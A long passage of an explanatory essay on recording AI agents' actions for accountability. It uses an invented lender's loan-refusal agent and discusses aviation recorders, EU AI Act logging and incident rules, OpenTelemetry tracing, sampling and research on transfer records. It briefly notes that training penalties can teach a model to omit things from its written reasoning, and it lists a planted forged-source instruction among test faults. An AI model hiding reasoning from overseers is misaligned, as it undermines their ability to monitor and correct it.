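The draft requires too little to guarantee that one record will serve all these jobs. For operational records, its table marks only the robot's clock time and a checksum as required. The decision and its reason are optional, so a care robot could meet the standard without giving the family an explanation. The checksum would reveal accidental damage, but not an edit by someone who then recalculates it.

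The draft's requirements also cover the data and its format, but not who may read it. This matters because Winfield's two aims are in tension. The 2017 proposal was meant to help establish responsibility, while the 2020 paper takes its model from aviation, where investigators study accidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. A single recorder can support both aims only if someone decides who gets the data for which inquiry.

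### Does fear of blame silence people?

The argument for separation is that people who fear blame record less and speak less freely, so investigators learn less and accidents recur. Many airlines and hospitals practise this separation internally. Winfield and colleagues describe safety teams that work apart from line management and keep what they collect out of disciplinary proceedings so that staff will be honest with them.

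In what aviation calls a *just culture*, an organization doesn't punish staff for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but it still acts on gross negligence and deliberate violations. The FAA's exception for criminal or deliberate acts reflects the same idea.

The main objections to secrecy are that injured people need evidence and that it protects companies as much as their employees. Both came up in Canada after an Air Canada flight struck the ground while landing in a snowstorm at Halifax in 2015. Ambulances took 25 people to hospital, and passengers sued the airline, its pilots, the aircraft's manufacturer, the airport and others. The captain could not remember many important details of the approach. Airbus, the manufacturer, asked for the cockpit recording to use in its defense. Canada's accident investigator, which held the only copy, opposed its release, as did two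 other defendants, Air Canada and the pilots.

The case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, where seven judges upheld the release and two dissented (*Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne*, 2022). Under the majority's test, a recording stays private by default. To obtain it, a party must show that it is relevant, has value as evidence and is necessary because the information isn't available elsewhere. A judge then weighs this against the effect on pilots' privacy and on safety. The dissenters would have sent the case to another judge. They thought the lower court's approach gave too little weight to privacy and safety and came close to releasing any recording that was relevant and reliable.

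The original 2019 order from the Nova Scotia Courts restricts the Halifax recording to the parties' lawyers, experts, consultants and insurers, for use in that litigation only. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the passengers' claim could go ahead on full evidence without the public hearing the crew.

Judges have seen little evidence that releases like this make pilots talk less. The judge in 2019 heard expert testimony that, in more than 50 years, the NTSB had found no sign that disclosure discouraged pilots from speaking in the cockpit or cooperating with investigators. US disclosure rules already apply to Air Canada's crews when they fly to the United States. The judge adopted an earlier judge's view that the feared effect was "nothing more than speculation". In 2010, an Ontario appeal court had ordered the release of a recording from an Air France crash. According to the press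 report *Canadian Court Requires CVR Disclosure*, one of its judges complained that nobody had shown that earlier releases had made pilots less cooperative.

This evidence is weaker than the judges made it sound. The NTSB can't count the remarks that pilots decided not to make. US investigators also publish transcripts rather than audio, so we can learn little from American experience about what would happen if employers or courts could use the audio freely. Still, crews need to talk to each other to fly safely, and the joking Delta crew talked even though they knew about the recorder. If disclosure had silenced crews, investigators would probably have found some sign of it in fifty years of investigating accidents.

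The best evidence for the chilling effect comes from voluntary reports. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. According to the country's air traffic service, Naviair, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, though, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole increase.

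It makes sense to protect statements more strongly than recordings, because fear can stop a pilot from writing a report but doesn't stop a recorder from running. English judges have done so. After a fatal air display crash, police asked for the accident investigators' files. According to the British pilots' union BALPA, the judges in 2016 refused to release witness statements and expert reports but released cockpit camera film under strict conditions. Prosecutors later showed the film to a jury, which acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

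### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies have adopted the same idea for outages. In 2012, John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described "blameless postmortems", in which engineers explain what they did, what they saw and what they expected, without fear of punishment. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends written reviews that identify contributing causes without blaming any person or team. The reasoning is that the engineer who typed the wrong command knows best why it looked right at the time. Both accounts draw on the companies' own experience rather than on a comparison with reviews that assign blame.

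In a blameless review of the refused loan, reviewers would ask why the document store could serve last year's policy without a warning. They might write only that "an engineer" had configured the store. That is enough information to repair the store, but it doesn't show the applicant who must answer for the refusal.

This is acceptable if the trace and the approval record keep the names. But the lender might treat everything connected with the incident as part of the confidential review. In US health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 guards against this. It protects certain safety analyses from use in court but excludes patients' original medical records, so a hospital can't make a chart secret by discussing it in a safety meeting.

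### What carries over to an agent

An agent has no license to lose and the harness writes the log, so fear won't make the agent record less. Penalizing a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning can, however, teach it to leave things out. The loan officer, the engineer who set up the document store, and the managers who answer for refusals do have something to lose.

Some of the lender's staff also control the recorder. An engineer can switch off content capture in a settings file, and a manager who dislikes what traces reveal can shorten how long the lender keeps them. An airline can't lawfully remove a recorder because a recording was embarrassing. Aviation combines compulsory recording with restricted use, and a lender that chooses what to record while claiming confidentiality for the result accepts the restriction without the obligation to record.

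The lending case also lacks an independent investigator. Annex 13 can keep recordings from the public because an outside body hears them and publishes a report. Ordinarily, the lender would hold the trace, investigate itself and publish nothing. If a law gave agent traces the same protection as cockpit recordings, the applicant would get neither the trace nor a report on it.

Aviation's separation of flight data, voice recordings and analysis is more useful. Tool calls, the policy version and the grounds for refusal resemble flight data, and disclosing them would not make anyone less candid. A model's recorded reasoning may read like cockpit conversation, but the model has no privacy to protect. The applicant's data in that reasoning does need protection. The officer's approval is an official act, closer to a pilot moving a control than to a pilot talking. A copy of the officer's screen is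 more like cockpit audio, since it may show hesitation, private messages and other customers' files.

**Invented example: permitted uses the lender might set**

| Material | Engineers | Applicant | Regulator or court | Officer's manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version, tool calls, grounds for refusal | Yes | Yes, in readable form | Yes | Yes |
| Approval, with the officer's name | Decision only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
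| Copy of the officer's screen | No | No | When necessary to settle a dispute | Only in a formal inquiry |
| Engineers' blameless review | Yes | Facts only | Facts only, unless a court orders more | Not for discipline |

These rules would let an engineer debug the approval step without learning who the officer was, and let the applicant find out who approved her refusal. But they are only company policy, whereas the FAA's promise not to punish pilots has the force of regulation. A court could still order the lender to hand over the screen copy and the whole review, and the lender should warn its staff of this before they rely on the table.

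Managers will be most tempted to use the screen copies. With a few thousand of them, the lender could easily rank its officers by how long each spends on a file, and doing so might look like diligence. But officers who learned of the ranking could open the file, wait two minutes and click "approve", and the next investigator would have a record of careful review that never took place.

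## Checking which laws require a record

Unlike an airline, a lender can choose how much to record unless some law applies. In the EU, the main one is the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. If the invented lender is based in the EU, the Act will probably require it to keep logs from December 2027, but the purposes of those logs are closer to the engineer's than to the applicant's.

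### When an agent is high-risk

The logging duties cover only high-risk AI systems, and the Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways for a system to qualify. It can be a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product has to pass an outside assessment before sale. Or its provider can intend it for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education or policing. Both depend on the system's intended use, not its autonomy. The logging duties therefore cover a simple agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not one that rewrites a company's software unsupervised for a week.

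Annex III covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so it excludes loans to companies. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that it also excludes fraud detection. But a credit system with a built-in fraud check is still high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*.

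The lender probably can't avoid Article 6 by arguing that its agent only prepares files for a loan officer. The article exempts some systems that perform a "preparatory task", but never one that profiles people, which in EU law means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's finances. The agent does that when it compares the applicant's file with the lending policy, regardless of who approves the loan afterwards. A provider that relies on the exemption must also document its reasoning, register the system and show its assessment to authorities on request.

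It will stay unclear for a while whether some borderline systems count as high-risk. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but published only a non-binding draft in May, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). In September, its online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to a draft.

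The lender's duties also depend on where it got the agent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the lender's engineers wrote the harness around another company's model, the lender is both. If it bought the finished agent, it is normally only a deployer and can keep only the logs that the provider designed the agent to produce.

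### The postponement to December 2027

The EU postponed the logging duties days before they were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in products have until 2 August 2028. The recitals, which explain the law's reasons, cite delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Cooley (2026), another law firm, lists credit among the uses covered by the postponement.

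Article 111(2) also exempts systems already in service when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. If the lender launched its agent in 2026 and never changed the design significantly, the logging duty would never apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

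Few agents go unchanged for that long. Arize (2026), a company that sells tracing software, gives the example of a team that in one quarter rewrites the agent's instructions, rebuilds its search index, moves to a newer model and adds two tools. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. But a system that predates the duty may never have had a conformity assessment, so there would be nothing to compare the change with. Of the team's four changes, switching models seems the most likely to count as significant. The lender would need a dated history of its changes to claim the exemption with any confidence, and many teams don't keep one.

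### What Article 12 asks for

Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes, and the table shows how these apply to the loan run.

**Invented example: the loan trace and the purposes in Article 12**

| Purpose | What an ordinary trace contains | What it usually lacks |
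|---|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the agent may present a risk, or a substantial modification | The credit bureau's timeout and the retry | Versions of the instructions and lending policy; any sign that the policy was old |
| Helping the provider monitor the agent after release | Durations, error rates and tool calls across many runs | How many refusals the lender later reversed |
| Helping the deployer monitor the agent in use | The 41-second wait and the approval | Who approved, and whether they could have rejected the proposal |

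All of these purposes concern how the system behaves over time. An engineer would want nearly everything in the middle column and most of what it omits. None of the purposes is to explain to the applicant why the lender refused her in particular, although a log that served these purposes well would often help to explain it.

Article 12 is also a rule about design. It requires that the agent be able to record, but doesn't explicitly require anyone to leave recording on. A lender that switched it off would still have a legal problem, because deployers must monitor the agent and follow the provider's instructions for using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

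The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Because the article requires these people's identity only for such systems, it is hard to argue that every high-risk system must record it.

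This weakens the ICML paper on the interaction-trace gap, which argued that logs without entries for handoffs and human oversight fail Article 12. The first purpose supports the paper better. If officers approve refusals without reading them, the agent may well present a risk, and a log that can't show this omits something relevant. A lender could reply that it monitors officers through approval rates and spot checks kept outside the trace, and nothing in Article 12 rules that out.

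### Two draft standards

Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose but doesn't define the level. Standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so the wording of the standards may matter more to engineers than that of the Act.

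The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and is part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European standards committee. CEN opened the draft for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the finished standard on 30 May 2027, which would leave providers of stand-alone systems about six months to implement it. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. Smith explains that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one ties it to the Act.

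VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the ISO standard. Under that draft, normal operation, automated monitoring and intervention by a person each trigger a log entry. Entries include error codes, retries, fallbacks, escalations, timestamps and component identifiers, plus user identifiers "where privacy permits". In the loan run, the log would cover the credit bureau's timeout in some detail. It would also record the officer's approval, possibly without the officer's identity. The draft doesn't fix a format, so it doesn't rule out OpenTelemetry spans.

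CEN's draft defines traceability broadly as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For Article 12, it narrows this to the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

The refused applicant's log could pass that test. The agent was the version that the lender had put into service, and it assessed a loan application, which is what the lender built it for. Consulting last year's lending policy would count as a deviation only if the lender had specified the current policy as part of the approved version. A log could therefore fully satisfy the draft's definition without showing whether the refusal was right. It could also fail over something the applicant would never ask about, because a trace that doesn't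 identify the versions of the harness and its instructions can't prove that they were the approved ones.

The draft also makes providers work out how much traceability they need. They must identify hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to harm, and check the characteristics of each against a table of extra requirements. If the harm is irreversible, the provider has to retain logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes economic interference with a fundamental right, whether or not the person knows about it. A lender can reconsider a refusal, but it can't give back a house the applicant lost because of it, and she might learn of the old policy only years later. A provider that applied this rule carefully could therefore keep some logs far longer than the Act's minimum.

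The draft has separate clauses on storage and retention and on log protection and privacy. It defines de-identification as removing the link between identifying details and the person they describe.

CEN's draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. This definition would help investigators a good deal, because a provider that logged such events would record that an approval never came instead of leaving a gap.

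### Keeping the logs and handing them over

According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can override them. The lender would have to keep its own record of the credit query but not the bureau's.

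LangSmith keeps traces for 14 days by default, about a thirteenth of the minimum. Its 400-day option would comply if someone at the lender chose it before the traces expired. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

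Neither article mentions sampling. Read literally, tail sampling looks like a failure to keep logs, because it discards spans that the harness has already generated, while head sampling leaves no log to keep. That distinction is odd, because this applicant has no record either way. The lender might defend a 1% sample by pointing to the purposes in Article 12. If the old policy caused 200 wrongful refusals a day, the sample would contain about two of them, and a reviewer who read them might soon notice the pattern. But the sample would be of little use to the other 198 people. Arize, which has a commercial interest because it sells tracing, advises its customers to keep every trace of a high-risk workflow unless their legal and risk staff agree otherwise. That advice seems right.

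Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must instead keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. They can also meet the Act's general monitoring duty by following those governance rules. Two lenders with identical agents might therefore have to keep the same trace for different periods if only one is a bank.

The six months are short compared with the ten years for which providers must keep technical documentation, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios points out. Three years after the refusal, the lender would still have to be able to show an authority how it designed the agent, but it might not have to be able to show what the agent did with her application.

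National authorities can ask for the logs that still exist. Article 21 of the Act requires providers to give a competent authority access to logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate. An equality body investigating discrimination has to request material through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That regulator must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The equality body keeps any direct powers it has under other laws.

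The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order a company to retain data the Office needs to check compliance. This would help someone whose complaint arrives in the fifth month, but the power covers only systems the Office supervises, mainly AI on very large online platforms and systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A national supervisor would normally remain responsible for the lender's agent. Articles 19 and 26 do not require a company to stop deleting logs when somebody complains.

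The applicant has fewer rights than the authorities. The lender must tell her that it used a high-risk system, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of such a system's role in certain decisions, but the Act gives her no right to the log.

### Does the law bar a repair?

Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A refused loan could plausibly fit only the last category. A refusal based on an outdated policy probably doesn't qualify, because EU law doesn't oblige a lender to follow its own latest rules. It might qualify if the lender had withdrawn the old policy because it disadvantaged women. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticizes the threshold as vague, and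 the European Commission (2025) has issued draft guidance on it.

A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. It is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

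Paragraph 6 of the article appears to ban repairs. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not perform any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who finds last year's policy in the document store will want to replace it at once. If the engineer does, an outside investigator who then reruns the application will get a different answer and may struggle to establish why the applicant was refused.

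The restriction only requires the provider to inform the authorities before making such changes, not to wait for their permission, and the same paragraph requires corrective action without delay. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* likewise describes a ban on making such changes without telling the authorities. The lender could copy the document store as it was, notify the authorities and make the repair, all in the same afternoon.

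It is unclear whether a repair counts as an "investigation". In ordinary English it doesn't, but the paragraph includes corrective action in the investigation that follows a report, so a cautious lender would send the notice anyway. Testing a theory on a separate copy of the agent should be safe, because it doesn't alter the system concerned. Changing the live agent's instructions to see whether the refusals stop is the kind of debugging that the paragraph restricts.

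A bigger problem is that engineers often repair things before anyone suspects a serious incident. The paragraph deals with what happens after a report, and it isn't clear whether it covers a change made on Monday to a fault that somebody recognizes as an incident on Friday. Even if it does, the engineer would have had no reason to think of it on Monday. The lender would be safer keeping every old version of the policy store and putting the version number in each trace, so that a routine repair doesn't destroy the evidence. The Act also requires a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk. Suspension stops further refusals without changing anything an investigator would want to examine.

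It is also doubtful whether anyone has to report yet. The 2026 amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, and the incident rules are in Chapter IX, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives their start date as 2 August 2026. But the rules apply to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, was postponed. On a literal reading, the reporting duty has begun, but no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An authority might not accept that reading, because the legislators could have postponed Article 73 as well and didn't.

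### Two common claims about Article 12

Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs, despite one claim that it does. It has no requirement for digital signatures, hash chains or storage that nobody can edit, and the articles on retention require companies only to keep the logs. The arguments for protecting logs are indirect. If an employee rewrites event 11, the lender has arguably failed to keep the log that its agent generated. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be secure against attack, which may extend to their logs, and companies can face fines for giving authorities misleading information. These provisions make it risky to falsify a log, but they don't oblige the lender to use technology that would expose the falsification. CEN's clause on log protection may set stricter requirements once the standard is final, though companies can choose to comply in some other way.

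Ordinary telemetry software might satisfy Article 12 with better settings than the usual ones, since the Act doesn't prescribe a format. Arize comes close to claiming that it already does, in a table that matches the article with OpenTelemetry traces of the agent's whole run, including model calls, tool arguments, retrieval results and handoffs, "with retention you've chosen deliberately". The usual settings provide less than that, with two weeks of retention, 1% sampling, no content and no policy version. Under them, the loan trace would miss the six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26, and the lender would struggle to meet the purposes in Article 12.

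No software can choose which events to log for the lender, though. The provider has to decide which situations could harm applicants and make sure the log would reveal them. An old policy in the document store is an obvious example in hindsight, but standard tracing wouldn't flag it.

Arize also admits that it doesn't offer tamper-proof records, so its customers can't prove that nobody edited a file. That doesn't breach Article 12, but it would matter to an applicant who had no reason to trust the lender.

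### Rules outside the AI Act

Some record-keeping rules do require protection against editing. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Since the rule was amended in 2022, they must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep an audit trail that lets an examiner recreate the original after any change or deletion. They must keep many of the records for three or six years. The rule doesn't cover loan applications, but it shows how explicit Article 12 could have been.

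Guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary, so a lender that ignores it breaks no law. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can reach, set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions, and keep monitoring it after release. This advice is more relevant than Article 12 to what the loan officer did. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on identifying and authorizing agents. NIST asked for comments on how to log an agent's actions verifiably and tie them to the person who authorized them, which for the lender would mean recording the officer's identity at event 11.

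## Choosing what to capture

Tracing software has no standard answer yet to NIST's question of how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorized it. The closest thing to a common format for agent traces is OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which fix the names of spans and attributes so that different tools can read the same data. They cover model calls and tool calls in some detail but don't specify where to record the person who authorized an action, such as a loan officer.

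### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry has separate kinds of span for invoking an agent, calling a model, running a tool and searching a document store. Every span has times and identifiers, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds attributes with different levels of obligation. A model-call span needs only two of these attributes, the operation's name (such as "chat") and the model provider's name. A tool span needs only the operation's name. Software should add the requested model and the conversation's identifier when it has them, and OpenTelemetry treats an agent's version the same way. Token counts, the tool's name and the exact model that answered are only recommended. Instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in, so they are recorded only if somebody turns them on.

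With default settings, event 8 in the loan run would therefore produce a span that includes the tool's name but neither the query nor the lending policy. If a search span lists the documents the search returned, each entry should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score. An engineer couldn't tell from those two fields that the policy was last year's, unless the lender puts the version in its identifiers.

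The provider name, one of the two required attributes, can also be wrong. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so tracing software may record "openai" as the provider of a model that another company hosts. OpenTelemetry warns that the value "may differ from the actual model provider". Such an error would matter to an applicant who asks which company received her bank statements.

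In the April 2026 version, the model, tool and agent spans have no attribute for a human approval or the result of a policy check. A team can add its own attributes, but it has to invent their names, so an outsider comparing two lenders would have to learn both sets of names.

The standard names aren't final either. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database company, dates the project's generative AI group to April 2024 and lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. In June 2026, the project moved the conventions to their own repository. As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

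Older tracing software should keep using the old names until a user switches it over, so a lender with two agents could have both old and new names in one store. For example, version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the provider attribute, so an investigator who searched for the new name would miss every run that the older software had recorded. The lender should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

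Engineers also have to write the code that produces the spans, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes substantial time for each new agent framework. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work while engineers review the plan and the code.

### Why the text is optional

OpenTelemetry leaves content capture off by default because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive. It mentions storage costs, regulation, and the need to control access to users' data separately from access to operational data. A team that wants the text can put it on the spans, which suits a test environment with little traffic and no real customers. It can also store the text elsewhere, with separate access controls, and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this second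 option for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data.

The second arrangement suits the lender better. An engineer could study the timeout at event 4 without opening the applicant's bank statements, and an investigator with permission could follow the references to the statements and read them.

If the lender captured the text of only one step, it should choose event 9. The input to a model call includes the chat history, which contains the results of earlier tool calls, so event 9's input would show the income figure from the second agent and the lending policy as the model received it. The output would contain the proposed refusal. The officer's approval came later, so it would need a separate record.

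The conventions also let a team install a hook, a function that receives the text of each model call and can upload it to outside storage. Tracing software that supports the hook should call it whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so the lender could keep 1% of its spans and still archive the text of all 10,000 daily runs. But when the sampler drops a span, it also drops the span's reference to the stored text, so the hook would have to save the run's identifier with the text. OpenTelemetry's page still lists a common way of recording these references as future work.

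### What sampling does to one applicant

Suppose a fault affects *k* runs, and the lender keeps each run with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one affected trace survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The chance that one particular applicant's trace survives is just *p*, however many other people the fault affects.

**Invented example: the lender keeps 1% of its runs**

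| Refusals affected by the same fault | Chance that at least one trace survives | Chance that this applicant's trace survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 1% |

If the system wrongly refuses 200 applicants a day, the engineers will almost certainly have a trace of at least one refusal within five days, but there will be no trace for about 990 of the 1,000 applicants affected by then. If the fault affected only one applicant, there is probably no trace of that refusal.

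Keeping every run with an error doesn't help much. Suppose the credit bureau times out in 3% of runs. The lender would keep those 300 runs and 1% of the other 9,700, or 397 in total. But a refusal based on an old policy doesn't itself cause an error, so the lender would keep its trace only if the bureau also timed out during that run or the random sample included it. The chance of that is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or just under 4%.

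A better rule would select traces by outcome. OpenTelemetry notes that tail sampling can keep traces according to the value of any attribute, so the lender could keep every refusal if the harness wrote the outcome on the root span. A regulator looking for discrimination would also need approvals to compare with the refusals, but a random sample could be enough if the lender records its sampling rate. But a tail sampler that can't keep up with the traffic may have to fall back on a simpler method, and the lender could then lose refusals on its busiest days.

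At its low volume, the lender has little reason to sample runs, and OpenTelemetry also lists regulation that prohibits dropping data as a reason not to sample. The text is the expensive part of the trace. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, calls a coding agent's telemetry output "a wall of text" that is costly to store and hard to understand. That is a good reason to trim the text or move it to cheaper storage, and the lender can do either while keeping the bare spans of every run.

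### What ordinary spans miss

Even a complete set of spans can omit the step at which a run went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many faults occur when the harness moves information between the text the model is reading, the history of the run, the memory that lasts between runs, and the outside world. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer:

- **Observation:** a tool's result enters the text that the model reads.
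- **Context assembly:** the harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and stored memories.
- **Compaction:** the harness replaces older text with a summary to make room.
- **Memory write:** the agent saves something for later runs.
- **Consolidation:** the harness merges saved memories.
- **Action:** the agent changes something outside itself.
- **Rollback:** the harness restores an earlier state.
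- **Delegation:** the agent passes a task to another agent.

The transfers matter partly because compaction can lose instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. If a summary drops the lender's instruction to ignore one-off bank charges, the spans will still show a series of model calls that finished without an error.

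To address this, they propose that the harness write a record at every transfer. Each record contains the time, who or what acted, the approval in force, and identifiers and source labels for the content before and after the transfer. It also lists the checks that ran and their results. For actions and rollbacks, it identifies the saved states involved.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, though they included privileged actions that somebody had approved. The other half contained injected faults, with 20 runs for each of six types:

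- a planted instruction with a forged source
- a constraint that compaction dropped
- a memory that had lost the limits on its use
- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old data on the model's server
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

| Record | Violations caught | Harmless runs flagged | Root causes located |
|---|---|---|---|
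| OpenTelemetry lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The ordinary spans led to false alarms on 42 of the 120 harmless runs because they had no lasting record of approvals, so an approved privileged action looked the same as an unapproved one. The lender would have this problem with every refusal that an officer properly approved. The fixed checks, which compare identifiers and need no model, missed only constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrase. A model added to check the summaries caught most of those.

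Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which mattered. The share of root causes located fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the fields that link content to its source. It fell to 65.0% without approvals and server states, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text.

In runs, these losses are 60, 40 and 18, which add up to exactly the 118 faults that the full record located. The first two losses also equal all the runs for three and two fault types, respectively. Each fault type apparently depended on a single group of fields, as one would expect if the researchers designed the fields around the faults they later injected. The 98.3% is therefore good evidence that the records work as intended, but weak evidence about faults the researchers did not anticipate.

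Another reason for caution is that Shah and Kathrotia built the records, the faults and the detectors, including the detector for ordinary spans. They found no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the lender would get about 250 false alarms a day. Shah and Kathrotia also say that broader tests with live models in production are still to come.

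None of the six faults resembles the lender's, either. The lender's document store was a trusted source and returned a genuine policy, so every source label would be correct. The record would include a digital fingerprint of the policy's text, but someone would have to compare it with the current policy's fingerprint to notice the problem.

### The case for capturing once

The experiment does support capturing a single trace for both jobs. Shah and Kathrotia used the same records to locate the step where a run went wrong, which is the engineer's task, and to check whether somebody authorized an action, which is the auditor's. The fields for approvals and server states, which a team interested only in repairs might omit, helped locate a third of the root causes. Shah and Kathrotia removed both kinds of field together, so the approvals' own contribution is unknown. If each fault type depended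 on only one kind of field, approvals would account for about half of that third.

A separate system for auditors would have to intercept the same transfers again. Its record could also differ from the first, for instance on whether the retry at event 5 counts as one credit query or two. The lender would then have to explain the discrepancy to a court that might already distrust it.

Recording transfers adds little work for the harness. Seven of the eight kinds took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record, and the eighth, compaction, took 81.6. Shah and Kathrotia say that a harness can emit their records as spans, so a team could add them to the tracing software it already has. The lender need not show everyone the whole record or keep it all in one place.

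### Eight fields for one action

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a second design, which is based on the needs of an investigation but has many of the same fields. Each action is recorded as one structured event with eight fields, and the events are linked in a hash chain so that later changes can be detected. The table shows the fields filled in for event 12, the refusal letter.

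**Invented example: the refusal letter as one event**

| Field | What it contains | Entry for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed, with its arguments | Send a refusal to this applicant |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks on the proposal, their verdicts and the version of the rules | "A person must approve refusals": escalate |
| Human approval | Whether somebody approved, who, when, and the prompt they saw | The officer's identity, the time, and the summary that the harness displayed |
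| Execution | What actually ran | The letter's final text and address |
| Effects | What changed, or the error | The mail system accepted the letter |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent used, with fingerprints, and whether it ran in testing or production | Last year's lending policy, the credit report, the income figure; production |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the code for the agent and its tools | The harness and the mail tool |
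| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None (for the income check, the first agent's request) |

Recording intent and execution separately is useful because they can differ. If the model proposed writing to the applicant and a bug in the harness sent the letter to her old address, a log with a single "action" field might contain only the proposal or only what was executed. The engineer needs both to find the bug, and the applicant needs both to show that she never received the letter.

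The approval field includes the prompt that the approver saw. For the lender, this could largely replace a copy of the officer's screen. The harness already has the text it displayed, and that text would show whether the officer could see the policy's date. Storing it wouldn't expose the officer's private messages or other customers' files.

The eight fields deliberately exclude recorded reasoning, partly because its form varies between model providers.

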